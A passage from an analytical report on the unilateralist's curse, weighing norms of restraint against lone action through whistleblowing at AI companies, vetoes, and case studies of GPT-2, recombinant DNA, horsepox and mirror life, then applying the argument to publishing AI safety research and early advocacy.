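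Decisive-case reasoning offers a better defence. Other people's silence counts against a step only if they would have acted had they thought it was good. Ellsberg's colleagues would have risked their careers and possibly prison, so many of them might have stayed silent even if they favoured a leak. Take the fifteen scientists from the earlier example, each right 75% of the time, and suppose that fourteen are so afraid that they act on only 5% of their favourable impressions. If the fifteenth has a favourable impression and sees that nobody has acted, she should still think the step is 68% likely to be good, by this report's calculation. Discounting could therefore have allowed the leak, whereas a ban on leaking secrets would have forbidden it however strong Ellsberg's evidence was.

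The working paper also discusses Galileo, whom the 2016 article leaves out. The principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped investigating and promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. Bostrom and colleagues call this "embarrassing for our argumentation". In a footnote, they suggest that Galileo may not have been in a unilateralist situation at all, because it is unclear whether many others could have done the same and whether everyone involved was pursuing the common good. The stakes also differed from those that make a ban attractive, because other astronomers could have corrected Galileo's mistake if he had been wrong about the planets.

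David Hornbein's essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites Stanislav Petrov, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman as people who did good by acting alone. Their cases are poor tests of what happens when people who share a goal disagree about a step that could do great and lasting harm. Schindler protected Jews from the Nazis and Tubman helped people escape from slavery, so their opponents did not share their goals. Semmelweis wanted doctors to disinfect their hands, which a hospital could try and then abandon. Petrov, a Soviet officer, decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm, so he held back from a step that might have led to war.

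Bostrom and colleagues suggest that history may make lone action look better than it was, because people remember the successes. Even so, the total could be positive if the successes were much rarer than the failures but also larger. Suppose ten lone initiatives out of a hundred gain 10 each and the other ninety lose 1 each, for a total gain of 10. People also forget good ideas that nobody dared to try, which biases the record against lone action.

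The working paper's other reply is that acting alone may have been a bad bet that happened to pay off. Bostrom and colleagues point out that such luck could last for centuries because the results were not independent. Many people were in effect making one large bet on science and innovation, and it won. If so, the record gives no reason to keep betting the same way. But this reply could explain away almost any run of successes.

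Commenters on Hornbein's essay disagree about whether the past is any guide. One argues that earlier inventors mostly affected how soon a technology arrived, whereas a single invention could now end human history. Another answers that people in every age could have said something similar. If the first commenter is right, the historical record comes from a period when mistakes did less harm, so it is little help in judging the cases where people propose bans.

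### Pressures that already hold people back

Bostrom and colleagues also consider the possibility that the curse has done more good than harm. Scholars in past ages may have deferred far too much to authority. If so, the curse would have pushed the amount of independent action closer to the right level, and removing it would have made things worse. In the working paper, they compare removing it to putting a new boot on one foot while keeping an old moccasin on the other.

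Hornbein thinks the pressures to conform are as strong as ever and will last as long as human nature does. They include the reflex Solomon Asch demonstrated in experiments where people gave plainly wrong answers to match the rest of a group. Punishments for dissent range from execution to a missed promotion.

Fear, loyalty or a norm can each lower the share of favourable impressions that people act on. The earlier example of the fifteen scientists can show when such pressures make a new norm of restraint harmful.

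| Share of favourable impressions acted on | Takes a good step | Takes a harmful step | Average gain per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | almost 100% | 99% | 0.01 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 87% | 0.07 |
| 14.5% | 82% | 43% | 0.20 |
| 5% | 44% | 17% | 0.13 |
| 2.5% | 25% | 9% | 0.08 |

If fear suppresses half of the scientists' favourable impressions, they are still much too bold, and a norm of restraint would help. If fear has already reduced the share to 5%, a norm that halves it again lowers the average gain from 0.13 to 0.08. So Hornbein is right that more restraint can do harm, but showing that people feel some pressure doesn't prove that it would.

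Bostrom and colleagues accept most of this. They say the case for their principle is decisive only where the curse is stronger than any existing bias against acting alone. They also think this bias has weakened in science since the Enlightenment, because scientists now win prizes for being original and being first. Their principle can allow for differences between fields, whereas a blanket ban restrains timid and reckless people equally.

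### Which bias is larger in AI safety

Employees of AI companies have had good reasons to keep quiet. Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* describes a June 2024 letter in which thirteen current and former workers, including Saunders, complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising their concerns publicly. Shortly before, Vox had revealed that OpenAI made departing employees choose between promising not to criticise the company and risking shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and that the company had removed it. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, reports that many insiders don't know, understand or trust the internal channels for raising concerns. According to The Information, one AI company responded to a campaign to get such policies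 published by sending a cease-and-desist letter.

Companies have made some changes, such as the policy OpenAI (2026) published in January, which protects employees' right to raise concerns, including about safety. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) found no public reports of retaliation at OpenAI between summer and November 2025. But we would expect the same silence whether employees felt safe or afraid. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (2025) notes that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, that employees could lose large future payouts, and that the company's whistleblowing channels ran through the legal team that would also defend it.

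In October 2026 three former OpenAI safety workers alleged that the company had fired them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their warning that the firings were having a chilling effect on former colleagues. OpenAI denied the allegations and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, employees who see colleagues lose their jobs in such a dispute have a reason to say less.

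In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin wants more employees to object, resign and speak out, and thinks the few who do have achieved a lot, partly because companies are afraid of losing talented staff. However, Transformer points out that executives also have a legitimate fear that employees could release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. A company where any of thousands of employees could leak its most dangerous research is in a unilateralist situation.

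A survey suggests that safety researchers outside such disputes may also overestimate how much restraint their colleagues want. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) surveyed about 125 people who work on making AI systems behave as intended. Respondents generally rejected the statement that such research should not be done if it has some chance of also making AI more capable, a rule close to a blanket ban. But they expected the community to see safety work and capabilities work as incompatible. A researcher who imagined a vote on a safety project that could also advance capabilities might therefore expect to lose when they would have won. The respondents were mostly volunteers who saw the survey on the forum LessWrong, so part of the gap may reflect who chose to answer.

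The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, has argued that its members tend to be too cautious. In *EA and the current funding situation* (2022), he observes that people are publicly criticised for the mistakes they make when they act, but hardly anyone is criticised for failing to start an organisation that should exist. But MacAskill was writing about how to spend a large amount of new money, much of it promised by Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed six months afterwards, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. One commenter had warned that so much money would attract people who were more willing to deceive. The episode is a reason to doubt insiders' impressions of how well they manage risk, although fraud is a different problem from honest people misjudging risks.

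In the experiments by Lewis and colleagues, by contrast, people acted alone too often. But the players weren't risking their jobs or friendships, so the games left out most of the pressures Hornbein describes.

A better test would compare what people privately think with what they do. Under the naive rule, if most of fifteen people favour a step, somebody will take it. If researchers found many feasible steps that needed few resources and that most people in the field favoured, but that nobody had taken, fear or deference would be a likely explanation. If people acting alone mostly took steps that nearly all their colleagues opposed, the curse would be the more likely problem. Reviewers could also compare past plans that people nearly dropped with those they nearly carried out. No such study of AI safety appears to exist.

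The objection may also be stronger for some kinds of action than for others. An employee who warns the public about a dangerous system risks losing their job and a great deal of money, while one who helps build the system, or is the first to publish an impressive result, can expect to be rewarded. The same person could be too timid about warnings and too bold about research. A general norm against acting alone would further discourage warnings, which people may already be too reluctant to give, and it would do little to slow research if people followed it mainly when it was convenient.

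### A veto is also a unilateral act

Bostrom and colleagues use a Norse myth to illustrate blocking, where one party alone can prevent an action instead of taking it. Hel, the goddess of the underworld, agreed to release the god Baldr if everything in the world would weep for him. Everything did except the giantess Þökk, so Baldr had to stay in the underworld.

If any one of Saad's ten organisations could veto a beneficial step, there would be a 65% chance that at least one would block it, the same as the chance that at least one would take a harmful step when each can act alone.

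The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council have such a veto. Some of their vetoes plainly serve national interests, but governments often defend their vetoes as serving the common good. In 2011 the United States blocked a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that it would hinder peace talks. How much a mistaken veto matters depends partly on whether others can get round it. Nobody could get round Þökk's refusal to weep, but countries can sometimes act outside the Council.

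Zack Davis applies the point to censorship, using the term "heckler's veto", which usually means stopping a speaker by shouting them down. An author acts unilaterally by publishing something that everyone else on a forum considers dangerous. If the forum has a board of reviewers who can each stop publication, a reviewer who does so against the judgement of all the others also acts unilaterally. The board can avoid this by voting.

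MacAskill calls the same problem the "bureaucrat's curse", in which everyone has a veto, so the most pessimistic person decides. MacAskill has seen something close to it without any formal veto. Someone asks for feedback on a plan, one person objects strongly, and going ahead then feels irresponsible even when it would be right. Some people had even cited the curse as a reason why organisations in the movement shouldn't compete with each other. MacAskill's remedy is to follow the median opinion, as a majority vote does.

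The principle of conformity applies to objectors as well as enthusiasts. Before vetoing a plan, objectors should ask how good the plan would be if everyone else had approved it. Under a norm of blanket abstention, they don't have to do anything similar.

Whether a ban puts the most pessimistic member in charge depends on how the group adopts, applies and lifts it. If a majority adopts a ban with clear boundaries, and a majority can lift it, neither the most pessimistic nor the most optimistic member controls the outcome. The most pessimistic member gains control if one respected objector can get a class of steps banned, or if everyone must agree to lift the ban. The same can happen if the ban covers "risky" steps and people treat a step as risky whenever anyone thinks it might do harm. Under that rule, if each member judges independently and is right 90% of the time, a good step would go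 ahead 12% of the time in a group of twenty and about 0.5% of the time in a group of fifty.

### When waiting has a cost

A pessimist's veto can increase the chance of disaster, but this is easy to miss because nobody seems responsible for what follows if nobody acts. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year. A risky step would have a 5% chance of causing the disaster immediately, but would otherwise halve the danger in every year from then on. Taking the step would raise the chance of disaster over three years from about 6% to about 8%, but lower it over ten years from about 18% to about 14%. Not acting is safer only if the danger will last for less than about five years.

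Suppose a step carries a 5% chance of immediate disaster, while the yearly danger starts at 2% and grows by one percentage point each year. The step becomes the safer choice during the fourth year, but someone who looked only at the 5% chance would rule it out.

Bostrom and colleagues' model can handle cases where waiting does harm, because it defines the value of a step as the difference between the outcome of taking it and the outcome of not taking it. A correct estimate of that value already includes the harm from waiting. Waiting can therefore be a mistake, but people who want to act, such as the leaders of companies racing to build advanced AI, have an incentive to exaggerate that harm. The claim that time is running out needs as much scrutiny as the claim that the step will work.

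### Losing independent opinions

A norm of deference can also make the majority's judgement worse, because people who expect to go along with the majority have less reason to form their own opinions.

A commenter on Hornbein's essay describes a population in which 90% take their opinion on some question from one guru. The other 10% follow various teachers, and all of them think the guru is wrong. The majority has contributed only one opinion, because its members all copy the guru. Suppose the guru and ten independent thinkers are each right 60% of the time, and the two possible answers were equally likely beforehand. If all ten disagree with the guru, the odds are about 38 to one that they are right, even though in a population of 100 they would lose a vote 90 to 10.

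The commenter also cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting. When forecasters who usually disagree reach the same conclusion, Tetlock recommends being more confident in it than any one of them is. This works only if they reached it independently. But somebody worried about the curse may want to discourage the nonconformists whose agreement would be most informative.

The commenter's solution is "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", meaning that people should form their own picture of the world but rely on many people's pictures when making important decisions. Bostrom and colleagues similarly advise people to comply in action and defy in thought. This answers the objection in principle, because members of a group can write down their opinions before any discussion and then follow the result.

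Thinking independently while conforming in action is harder in practice. Forming an independent opinion on a difficult question can take months, and people may not make the effort if they will never be free to act on the answer. Employers and funders may also prefer people who agree with them. MacAskill worried that effective altruists would come to believe whatever helped them get money, and even more that they would defer too much to people with a reputation for being clever.

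Some things can also be learned only by trying them. MacAskill imagines a funder who makes a hundred grants of $100,000 each. Ninety-nine achieve nothing, but the other reveals a way to spend $100 million that does 20% more good than the funder's next-best use of the money. The grants cost $10 million and the discovery is worth $20 million, so the experiment pays for itself. A committee that had to approve each grant in advance might have rejected the successful one. This example supports small trials whose failures would do little harm, but not steps that could do irreversible harm on the first try.

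The loss of knowledge is a more serious problem for a ban than for the principle of conformity. A group that votes still needs its members' opinions and has a reason to keep them independent. Once a group has banned a class of steps, nobody needs to assess particular cases. Fewer people will study them, so the group may not notice when the facts that justified the ban have changed. A regular review by people with no stake in the original decision would reduce this danger.

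### Disagreement about goals

The curse arises only among people who share a goal. Another commenter on Hornbein's essay thinks this is why Galileo and Ellsberg are such poor examples. The Church did not share the commenter's ethics, and many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed.

If people's goals differ, their refusal to take a step doesn't show that you have misjudged it, because they may agree with you about what would happen but not want it. The reason for discounting your own judgement then disappears. A majority vote also stops being a guide to which estimate is right, because it shows which goal has more supporters.

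Other people may still have good reasons to want limits on what you can do, because when more people with different goals can act alone, it is more likely that one of them will do something the rest consider terrible. But they need to justify those limits by appealing to fairness or striking a bargain, not by telling you that your estimate is probably too optimistic.

People concerned about AI disagree about both facts and goals. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, another leading researcher, considers it effectively zero. At least one of these estimates must be badly wrong, but such a large gap probably comes from different assumptions rather than small independent errors that would cancel out in an average.

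A 2026 survey by Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, *what is the alignment community thinking*, found differences over goals. It asked whether extra work on preventing suffering on a vast scale was more important than extra work on preventing existential catastrophe. On a scale from −5 to +5, a panel of 14 researchers leaned towards yes, at +1.2, and respondents from the wider community leaned towards no, at −1.2. The panel was more divided on this than on any other question. These results don't represent the field, because the organisers chose a panel with an unusual interest in suffering and in animals. The question also mixes values with facts, since people may disagree about how much each kind of work would achieve.

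One way to tell disagreements about values from disagreements about forecasts is to ask whether people would still disagree if they accepted the same forecast. Suppose everyone agrees that publishing a method would make human extinction slightly less likely but increase the expected suffering of AI systems. Those who still disagree about publishing it disagree about what matters, and the curse gives neither side a reason to defer. If they would agree once they shared a forecast, the model applies.

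People may also be wrong about whose interests they are serving. The working paper gives the example of a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could destroy it by leaving. If they believe the cartel serves the common good, they might follow the principle of conformity and stay, leaving everyone else worse off. Staff at an AI company could make a similar mistake. If they all equate the company's success with the good of humanity, a vote among them could silence an employee whose warning the public would want to hear.

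## What happened when researchers held back or went ahead

A norm of holding back works only if the people who could break it choose not to. Scientists have tried such norms, with very different results. OpenAI withheld a language model in 2019 until other people copied it. Biologists in the 1970s paused some experiments while they agreed on rules. In 2018, a team of virologists published work that many of their peers would have withheld. Since 2024, a group of scientists has asked everyone to give up a line of research that nobody can yet carry out.

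### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects. It published a version less than a tenth of the full size and withheld the full model because people might use it to automate fake news, spam and fake accounts. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that some other researchers could copy the model, but expected that withholding it would limit how many people could release it at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish.

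In June a student, Connor Leahy, announced that he had built a copy of the full-sized model and would release it on 1 July. The project had taken him about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros, with free computing power from a Google programme for researchers. Leahy thought a release would help people deal with online misinformation, but he asked anyone who disagreed to tell him why before he went ahead.

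Three OpenAI researchers talked with Leahy for an hour without changing his mind. He changed it after a conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concluding that the precedent mattered more than this particular model. He reasoned that somebody would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that by then researchers needed to be in the habit of waiting when a colleague raised a safety concern. He cancelled the release six days after his first announcement.

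Leahy still believed most of his original arguments, and many of the people who wrote to him, perhaps a majority, wanted him to publish the model. If he had let them vote, he might well have done so. His decision not to publish fits the advice of Bostrom and colleagues to comply in action and defy in thought, but he was complying with the wishes of one company, which had decided for itself what to withhold.

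The copy was also easy to give up because it was much worse than the original, as Leahy found when OpenAI helped him test it. On one standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, where lower is better, it scored 44 against 19 for OpenAI's model, and on another test it scored 109 against 9. Leahy judged it no more dangerous than the small version that OpenAI had already published, but he thought its faults were easy to fix and that even a flawed copy could save somebody else computing time.

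Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of GPT-2 on 22 August. *OpenGPT-2*, their write-up with colleagues, reports that the students had never worked on language models before, adapted existing code and used about $50,000 worth of computing. Their copy predicted text about as well as the original on most of the datasets they tried. They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy, and that if two beginners could copy it, a great many other people could too. They also thought that large language models were the best tool for countering machine-written text, so a release would help defenders.

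The students had tried several times to reach OpenAI's researchers with technical questions, without success. Leahy spoke with OpenAI for an hour after he publicly announced a release date, and Shlegeris confirmed that he wouldn't have got in touch otherwise. A researcher who prepares a release quietly may never hear the arguments against it.

OpenAI published the full model on 5 November 2019, about eleven weeks after the students released one of similar quality, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That is only mildly reassuring, since machine-written spam is hard to recognise, but nobody seems to have traced serious harm to either release.

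Leahy's restraint delayed very little, since even a good copy from him would have reached the public only seven weeks before the students' version. As in the earlier calculation about partial compliance, one person's abstention achieves little when others don't abstain. Leahy had mainly hoped to set a precedent, which lasted about ten weeks. He later co-founded EleutherAI, which from 2021 published open models in the style of GPT-3, the successor that OpenAI also kept private. His decision did show that strangers could talk someone out of acting even when he had the means to act and no obligation to anyone.

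The students were right that others could copy the model. But anyone able to take a dangerous step can make the same argument, because being able to do something is always some evidence that others can too. Whether that justifies going first depends on how soon the others would act and how much harm could happen in the meantime. Eleven weeks made no visible difference with GPT-2, but they might with a model that could help someone make a weapon.

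### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to put genetic material from one organism into another. Some worried that an engineered virus or bacterium might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments until they understood the dangers better. The letter also proposed an international meeting, which took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California.

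The participants agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to the danger of each experiment, but that scientists should keep putting off the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued rules based on this approach. The NIH relaxed them over the following years as the work proved safer than people had feared.

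Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, quotes a less flattering account of the meeting from the historian Luis Campos. Nobel laureates argued on both sides, hardly anyone discussed the people the technology would affect, and participants didn't start on guidelines until lawyers brought up liability. The scientists did deliberate as a group, but fear of lawsuits helped them agree.

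The pause held, as far as anyone knows, but researchers broke the later rules at least once. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to copy the insulin gene, used a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet approved. The team destroyed the results and started again.

A pause is much easier to keep than a permanent ban. Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that someone breaks the agreement. The chance of a breach is about 7% over the seven months between Berg's letter and the Asilomar meeting, and 91% over twenty years. The monthly risk would probably also be higher under a permanent ban, because someone who disagrees with a pause loses only a few months by waiting and can argue for their experiment at the meeting.

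The biologists also used the time to sort experiments into finer categories of risk. The letter had asked people to put off whole types of experiment because nobody yet knew how to tell the dangerous ones from the rest. By 1976 there was a scheme for doing that, and the pause was no longer needed for most of the work. A ban with no review date gives people less reason to work out such a scheme. But a pause may reach its review date before the safety questions are answered, and people who want to resume can then say they kept their side of the agreement.

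### Horsepox

In January 2018, a team at the University of Alberta published a paper describing how it synthesised horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus. Horsepox isn't known to be a serious danger to people, but smallpox was one of history's worst diseases until vaccination ended it. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

Tonix, the American company that funded the work, hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. The team's leader also wanted to settle whether such a synthesis was possible, so that governments would plan for it. Critics answered that vaccines already existed, and that the paper would make it easier for someone to recreate smallpox. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, added that news coverage had explained the implications to people who would never have read the paper, which would mean that the public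 dispute itself did some of the damage.

The researchers did not decide entirely alone. They told a World Health Organization committee about the virus in late 2016, after they had made it. Two leading journals rejected the paper, partly because of the danger and partly for other reasons. A third, *PLOS ONE*, referred it to a committee on research that could be misused, which concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks.

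The group that deliberated was within a single journal. Authors rejected by one journal can try another, so the journal with the most favourable view decides whether a paper is published. The journals that agreed in the early 2000s to screen dangerous papers had not agreed to respect each other's refusals.

Nobody is known to have misused the paper, but that doesn't settle the dispute, because the feared harm could come decades later and the hoped-for vaccine could still prove useful. In another case, staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it to undermine nuclear secrecy. Only four governments are thought to have known the mechanism at the time, and all had kept it secret. More than three decades later, Bostrom and colleagues still thought it was perhaps too soon to say whether publication had been a mistake.

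American rules have since become stricter. Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), federal agencies may not fund work that recreates an extinct or eradicated biological agent if the result could seriously harm society. This funding rule would probably not have stopped a Canadian team with a private sponsor, and according to the policy, stopping all such research by American organisations would take further legislation. The policy also lets journal editors choose how strictly they review risky papers.

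### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things are either left-handed or right-handed, like gloves. The amino acids in proteins are almost all left-handed, and DNA is right-handed. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not recognise a mirror bacterium, and it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

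In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists (who design and build biological systems) and ethicists met to suggest ambitious projects to the US National Science Foundation, and making mirror bacteria became a favourite. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," one participant, John Glass, told Ornes. The foundation awarded two grants that year worth nearly $4 million in total, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

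Nobody at the meeting was an immunologist or a specialist in infectious disease. Because everyone lacked the same knowledge, they shared the same error, and the project would have passed under either a majority vote or a unanimity rule.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, had started to look into mirror life as a possible catastrophic risk, and in 2019 it began funding Esvelt's biosecurity research. In February 2022 Esvelt described his worries about mirror life to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman took them to ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, and none could dismiss them. By early 2024 a larger group was trying to refute the idea that mirror cells would threaten human existence. It included Kate Adamala, who had shared in one of the 2019 grants.

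On 12 December 2024, 38 researchers argued in the journal *Science* that no one should create mirror organisms unless new evidence showed that it would be safe. They also published a 299-page technical report. Before publishing, they had briefed the White House, the United Nations and several governments.

The norm came out of group deliberation, but the group chose its own members. The 38 signatures aren't 38 independent judgements, because the authors had worked through the same evidence together and anyone who was still unconvinced had no reason to sign. Coefficient Giving also helps pay for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that promotes discussion of the risk and asked the National Academies to hold a workshop on it. In the group's favour, it set out to prove itself wrong, and several members were arguing against their own research plans.

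Support outside that circle is harder to measure. After a February 2025 meeting at Asilomar, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement about mirror life, the meeting's organisers write in Think Global Health. It said that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would pose no severe risks. However, a statement from that meeting needed the support of only 10% of attendees, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'* describes a poll at another event, whose 125 participants included biosafety officers, scientists and congressional staff. Asked whether to prohibit research explicitly aimed at creating mirror organisms at this stage, 27% said yes, 31% said no and 42% were unsure.

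Some critics think the danger is exaggerated. Andrew Ellington, who develops synthetic organisms at the University of Texas, expects mirror bacteria to compete badly with natural ones. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, he compares restricting the research to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime 30 years later. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reports a complaint that the technical report neglected the immune system's ability to respond and the many drugs already available. Esvelt replies that nobody has seriously refuted the central claim. Some parts of that claim can't be tested without making mirror bacteria, but experiments on how immune systems react to mirror molecules could reduce the uncertainty.

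### How much the mirror-life norm would cost

Society would lose little by giving up mirror organisms, because few people can name a practical use for one. Mirror molecules are more valuable because they last longer in the body. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* gives the example of etelcalcetide, a drug for dialysis patients that consists almost entirely of "right-handed" amino acids. How much the norm sacrifices therefore depends on how much of the research leading up to a mirror organism scientists have to give up.

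The main dispute is over the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machine that cells use to build proteins. Adamala would stop short of building one, because she thinks the remaining steps to a mirror cell would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, thinks a mirror ribosome could make useful medicines and would still be far from a living organism. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (2025), Zhu calls for the two sides to bridge their differences.

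Evans, Devaraj and colleagues (2025) agree that nobody should make mirror bacteria, and two of them were invited into the group that prepared the call. They object that it didn't specify which earlier research should remain open. Readers could take it to allow everything up to the last step or to rule out much of biochemistry. They suggest a series of clear barriers where scientists would have to stop and reassess, and argue that everybody should be able to see when someone crosses one. They say the mirror ribosome could be the forbidden step for now.

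Their model is the line between editing a patient's own cells and making changes that the patient's descendants would inherit, which they say has held for 50 years. But the Chinese scientist He Jiankui crossed it in 2018 by editing embryos that became twin girls. Other scientists condemned him and a Chinese court sent him to prison, so the norm survived, but only because a single breach wasn't a catastrophe, as it might be with mirror life.

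In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue against any plan to adapt the rules along the way, because they expect few reliable warning signs and think the first successful experiment might also be the moment when containment becomes impossible. A series of barriers could still work if the first one stops research far enough short of the organism and scientists don't treat each reassessment as a formality.

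### Where mirror life stands in 2026

Mirror life doesn't exist yet. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to develop it in the next ten to 30 years. In March the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails to be in place well before then. An ethics committee at UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, has recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. The U.S. government's July policy prohibits federal funding for creating mirror organisms, and the Sloan Foundation and some other private funders have also refused to pay for work that would lead to one. Britain's main public research funder has only added the subject to its guidance on research open to misuse, according to *Danger in the mirror* in The Biologist. No binding global ban exists, and restrictions on funding miss much of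 the privately financed work.

Accounts differ on whether anybody still wants to build one. Organisers of the 2025 statement know of no scientist with that long-term goal. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues write in their strategy paper that some laboratories have stated that goal and that some scientists may go ahead despite the risks. Both accounts could be true if the laboratories have since dropped their plans.

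Two years without a breach is weak evidence that the norm against creating mirror life works, since nobody could have broken it. It is also easier to give up something that doesn't exist yet. Biosafety Now complains that the 2025 Asilomar meeting agreed on mirror life but not on gain-of-function research, where work is already under way and scientists have careers and grants to lose.

### Comparing the cases

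| Case | Who could act | Discussion | Enforcement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Many people with modest resources | Public, after OpenAI had decided | None | Two students released a copy within about six months; no serious harm known |
| Recombinant DNA | A limited number of specialist laboratories | Open letter, then an international meeting | Peer pressure, later funders' rules | The pause held until rules replaced it |
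| Horsepox | Few teams, but many journals | Mostly after the virus existed | Nothing that bound every journal | Published; no misuse known |
| Mirror life | Nobody yet | Private among experts, public since December 2024 | Funding limits and peer pressure | No breach known; not yet tested |

The pattern fits the theory, since restraint failed where many people or journals could act separately and held where a small community had agreed to wait for a meeting. But the cases differ in many other ways, so the number of people or journals able to act may not be the reason. For example, the biologists of 1974 also faced a shorter wait than anyone else in the table, and many of them depended on the same funders.

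None of these cases shows whether holding back was better than going ahead. Neither release has led to a known disaster, and nobody can say what would have happened if the biologists had carried on in 1974. The students and the virologists may have judged correctly, or they may have taken a bad risk that hasn't yet caused harm.

Four cases are also too few to give a rate of success, especially when they were chosen for being well known and different from one another. Even if they had been a random sample and restraint had held in all of them, the usual statistical test would not rule out a true failure rate as high as 53%. A larger sample of the same kind would still be biased, because a breach like Ellsberg's becomes famous, while people who quietly hold back usually leave no trace.

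## Which AI safety strategies the argument reaches

The curse gives people a reason to hold back from some risky safety strategies but not from others. It depends on who can take the step, how they judge it and what happens if they are wrong. Six questions cover most of this:

- How many people or organisations can take the step alone? If only one can, nobody selects the most optimistic judge, and the curse doesn't arise.
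- Do they share goals? If they want different things, their refusal to act isn't evidence that you have misjudged the step.
- Are their errors independent? Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also make consultation less useful.
- Can anyone undo the step? If not, one mistake is final.
- Does other people's inaction carry information? It does only if they could have acted, considered it and had no other reason to hold back.
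- Is a group decision available? If it is, a ban usually gives up good steps for little in return.

### Publishing safety research

Research that makes AI safer can also make it more powerful. Training language models to follow instructions, for example, made them less likely to produce harmful text, but it also made them much more useful as products.

Any team with such a result can publish it, and nobody can take it back once others have read it. Safety researchers broadly share a goal, and their errors are partly shared too, because they read the same papers and make similar guesses about how close dangerous AI is.

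A team that has just found something new learns little from other teams' silence, since most of them don't have the result. Their silence is more informative when dozens of laboratories could easily have written up the same idea.

Researchers, including the students who copied GPT-2, often argue that somebody else will publish the result anyway. If another team would publish it in six months, publishing now brings both the benefits and the harms forward by six months. If the harm in each month is twice the benefit, publishing early is still a mistake, though a smaller one than if nobody else would publish. Expecting another team to publish therefore lowers the stakes, but it isn't evidence that the benefits outweigh the harms.

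A delay matters more when defenders can use the time. If a weakness takes three months to repair, giving the people who can repair it three months' notice before everyone else is told may prevent most of the harm. Companies can also agree on what to tell the public. In early December 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #197*, eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography. Together with the US government, they urged a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers.

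A single paper probably does little to help rivals catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. Following closely includes training on American models' outputs, copying methods that American companies have already proved, stealing secrets and reading blog posts about promising techniques. If all of that together is worth about seven months, most individual safety papers must be worth far less. (The estimate doesn't cover how much a paper might speed up the leading companies themselves.)

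The curse applies to publication, but it mainly supports asking for a second opinion. In the earlier example of a dangerous discovery, consulting two to four colleagues removed most of the risk. A ban makes more sense for the few results where one mistake could be disastrous and even sharing them with reviewers is a security risk, such as a working method for getting a model to help build a biological weapon.

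### Campaigning early

*Digital minds advocacy* lists several things an organisation could do alone about the treatment of AI systems: start a rights movement, make the subject a lasting issue in national politics, persuade governments to legislate, or confront companies that seem indifferent. Saad worries that doing any of these too soon could provoke a backlash that makes all later work harder. If the subject became partisan, ending the campaign would not easily make it neutral again.

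In Saad's example, bringing the subject into politics later would probably produce better policies because the science would be further along, but those policies might come too late to prevent widespread mistreatment. Reasonable advocates can therefore disagree about the best date, and if each acts on their own estimate, the campaign will start on the earliest date any of them favors.

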